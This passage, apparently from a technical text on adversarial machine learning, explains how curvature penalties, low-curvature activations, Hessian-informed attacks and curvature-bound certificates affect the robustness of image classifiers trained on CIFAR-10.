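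### Repairing FGSM training with a curvature penalty

CURE and LLR replace the attacked image with a penalty. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, kept the attacked image and added the penalty to it. Their method, FGSMR, minimises

L(x + εs) + λ‖∇L(x + εs) − ∇L(x)‖₂

where s = sign(g). The gradients come from the two ends of the FGSM step, so the penalty covers the full distance over which FGSM training can bend the loss. They had noticed that accuracy under PGD collapsed during FGSM training just as this change in the gradient surged.

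On an 18-layer residual network at 8/255, the penalty prevented the collapse. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy was 9.1% after FGSM training, 45.8% after FGSMR and 44.4% after PGD training. FGSMR took half as long to train as PGD training with 20 steps. This time saving is smaller than the researchers' count of three forward and backward passes for the attack and penalty might suggest. Differentiating the gradients probably accounts for much of the difference.

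The claim that FGSMR beats PGD training is less well supported than the claim that it repairs FGSM training, because the PGD-trained network used for comparison was not a strong one. A network of the same type in a 2021 experiment kept 49.25% accuracy at the same budget under PGD with 20 steps and five restarts. Huang and colleagues did find that FGSMR outperformed their own PGD training by 0.6 to 3.7 points on all six architectures they tried, and produced lower curvature each time. However, the narrowest network had the lowest curvature under both training methods and was also the least robust, so low curvature did not identify the best architecture.

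### Activations that bend less

The 2021 experiment comes from Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Instead of penalising curvature, they changed the activation function σ. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the Hessian of the output is

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An activation with a small second derivative therefore makes the output bend less, unless training compensates with larger weights.

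The experiments used 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and measured accuracy under attack. The last column gives results for the weights that did best on held-out images, rather than the weights at the end of training.

| Activation | Largest σ″ | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
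| ReLU | Undefined at the kink | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GeLU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

Switching from ReLU to SiLU cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-100, SiLU raised the final accuracy on attacked test images from 18.81% to 24.29%, but stopping the ReLU network's training early would have given 25.91%.

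Another experiment suggests that less curvature is not always better. The activation x·sigmoid(βx) has a largest second derivative of β/2, so raising β increases its curvature. When Singla and colleagues raised β from 0.5 to 10, accuracy on attacked test images rose from 45.24% to 50.63%. Low-curvature activations seem to limit how closely a network can fit its training attacks, which prevents overfitting but can also leave the network too inflexible.

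The effect didn't require a smooth activation function. Leaky ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from k to 1. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 made the kink milder and reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 4.

### What an attacker gains from the Hessian

An attacker can use curvature in several ways. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts try to maximise the quadratic approximation itself, with an old optimisation method called Frank–Wolfe:

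1. Start with a step v along the gradient.
2. Compute the slopes of the quadratic approximation at v, which are g + Hv.
3. Find the best single step for those slopes. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is ε sign(g + Hv).
4. Move v towards that step, all the way in the first round, two thirds of the way in the second, half in the third and so on.

The result stays within the budget because it is an average of two permitted perturbations. Each round needs one new gradient to estimate Hv, so N rounds require N + 1 gradients.

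If the loss doesn't bend downwards in any direction, each round raises the quadratic or leaves it unchanged. But this doesn't guarantee a good perturbation, because maximising the quadratic is difficult even when H is known exactly. In the three-class example, both slopes are positive at (1, 1), so a method that starts there stays there and misses the corner where the loss is highest, (1, −1). Starting at (1, 0.9) makes the second slope negative, and the first round jumps to that corner.

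With an ℓ2 budget, three rounds of the quadratic attack did as well as ten steps of PGD or slightly better on robust CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, using four gradients instead of ten. On normally trained networks the quadratic attack was much weaker. So the Hessian is most useful on smooth losses, where ordinary attacks miss less. Comparing the quadratic attack with four steps of PGD would better show how much the curvature information contributes, because the later PGD steps may add little on robust networks.

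The attack was more useful in training. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts add a penalty on L(x + v) − L(x), the increase in loss that the attack causes, and call the method SCORPIO. With three rounds it reached 50.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, one point below adversarial training with ten steps. This result doesn't isolate the effect of low curvature, because with a penalty weight of 1 the loss on the unaltered image cancels out and SCORPIO becomes adversarial training with a different attack.

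Yao and colleagues used the Hessian to change the direction of the gradient step, but this made the attacks weaker. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 15.25% under FGSM and 29.64% under its Hessian version. It was 12.37% under the ordinary ℓ2 gradient step and 22.93% under the Hessian version of that step. Ten-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 4.46%.

The theory of the best ℓ2 perturbation suggests why. That perturbation divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by ν − λᵢ, which favours directions of strong upward curvature. Yao and colleagues' description appears to mean a Newton step, which divides by λᵢ instead. With eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and ν = 5, the best perturbation divides the two components by 1 and 4, while the Newton step divides them by 4 and 1. Newton's method is designed to find a minimum quickly, so it shrinks the step along the directions of strongest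 upward curvature, which are the ones an attacker wants.

Lee and Chandrakasan used curvature only to choose where PGD starts. They take a random direction d, estimate Hd from two gradients, and start PGD in the direction of the result. Multiplying by H enlarges the components of d along the most curved directions. In the three-class example, if d = (0.6, 0.8), which is only 8° from the unhelpful diagonal, Hd is about 84° from it. PGD then starts close to the line that contains both of the best corners. (The multiplication enlarges downward curvature too, so the starting point can also be a bad one.)

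They tested this on the wide network with excessive weight decay that had misleadingly resisted short PGD attacks. All the attacks used the same number of backward passes as five-step PGD, so spending two on the starting point left fewer for the steps. Plain PGD left 7.11% accuracy, and the curvature-based start left 4.82%. A start based on BFGS, which estimates the inverse Hessian from successive gradients, left 3.60%. Both starts made the attack stronger for the same number of passes, but plain PGD also breaks this network with 100 steps, so using curvature only made the attack faster.

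### Turning a curvature bound into a guarantee

None of these attacks can prove that a network is robust. A limit on the curvature everywhere can. Let f be the correct class's logit minus a rival's logit, and suppose that f never bends downwards with a curvature of more than M in any direction, at any image. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length r,

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖r − ½Mr²

The rival can't overtake the correct class while the right side is positive, so no perturbation shorter than

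(√(‖∇f(x)‖² + 2Mf(x)) − ‖∇f(x)‖)/M

can change the order of the two. The formula has the same form as the lower bound in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' theorem. That theorem assumes that the quadratic approximation is exact, whereas here M limits the error wherever the attacker goes, and the result is a guarantee. With f(x) = 2, a gradient of length 1 and M = 1, the certified distance is 1.24. If M = 100, it drops to 0.19. To certify a prediction, one repeats the calculation for every rival and takes the shortest distance.

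Singla and Feizi develop curvature certificates in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). A sharper certificate uses more of the true function. For any η ≥ 0, half the squared distance to the decision boundary is at least

min_δ [½‖δ‖² + ηf(x + δ)]

because at a point on the boundary f is zero and only the first term remains. Finding such a minimum is normally hard. But if ηM is less than 1, the term ½‖δ‖² bends upwards strongly enough to cancel any downward bending of ηf. The whole expression then has a single minimum, and gradient descent can find it. Trying different values of η gives the best bound.

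The difficulty is finding a useful M. For one hidden layer, the formula for the Hessian gives a bound from the weights and the largest second derivative of the activation, which rules out ReLU because of its kinks. For deeper networks, one can combine the layers. If an inner function has slope at most A and curvature at most a, and an outer function has slope at most B and curvature at most b, the combination has curvature at most

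bA² + Ba

These bounds can grow very quickly. Suppose each of ten layers has curvature at most 1. If each also has slope at most 1, the bound for the whole network is 10, and a margin of 2 with a gradient of length 1 gives a certified distance of 0.54. If each layer instead has slope at most 2, the bound is 523,776 and the certified distance falls below 0.003. Certifying the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image through an ℓ2 ball would require a distance of 1.74. A certificate of this kind therefore needs training that keeps the slope and curvature of every layer small, which is much stricter than requiring the loss to look flat around the test images.
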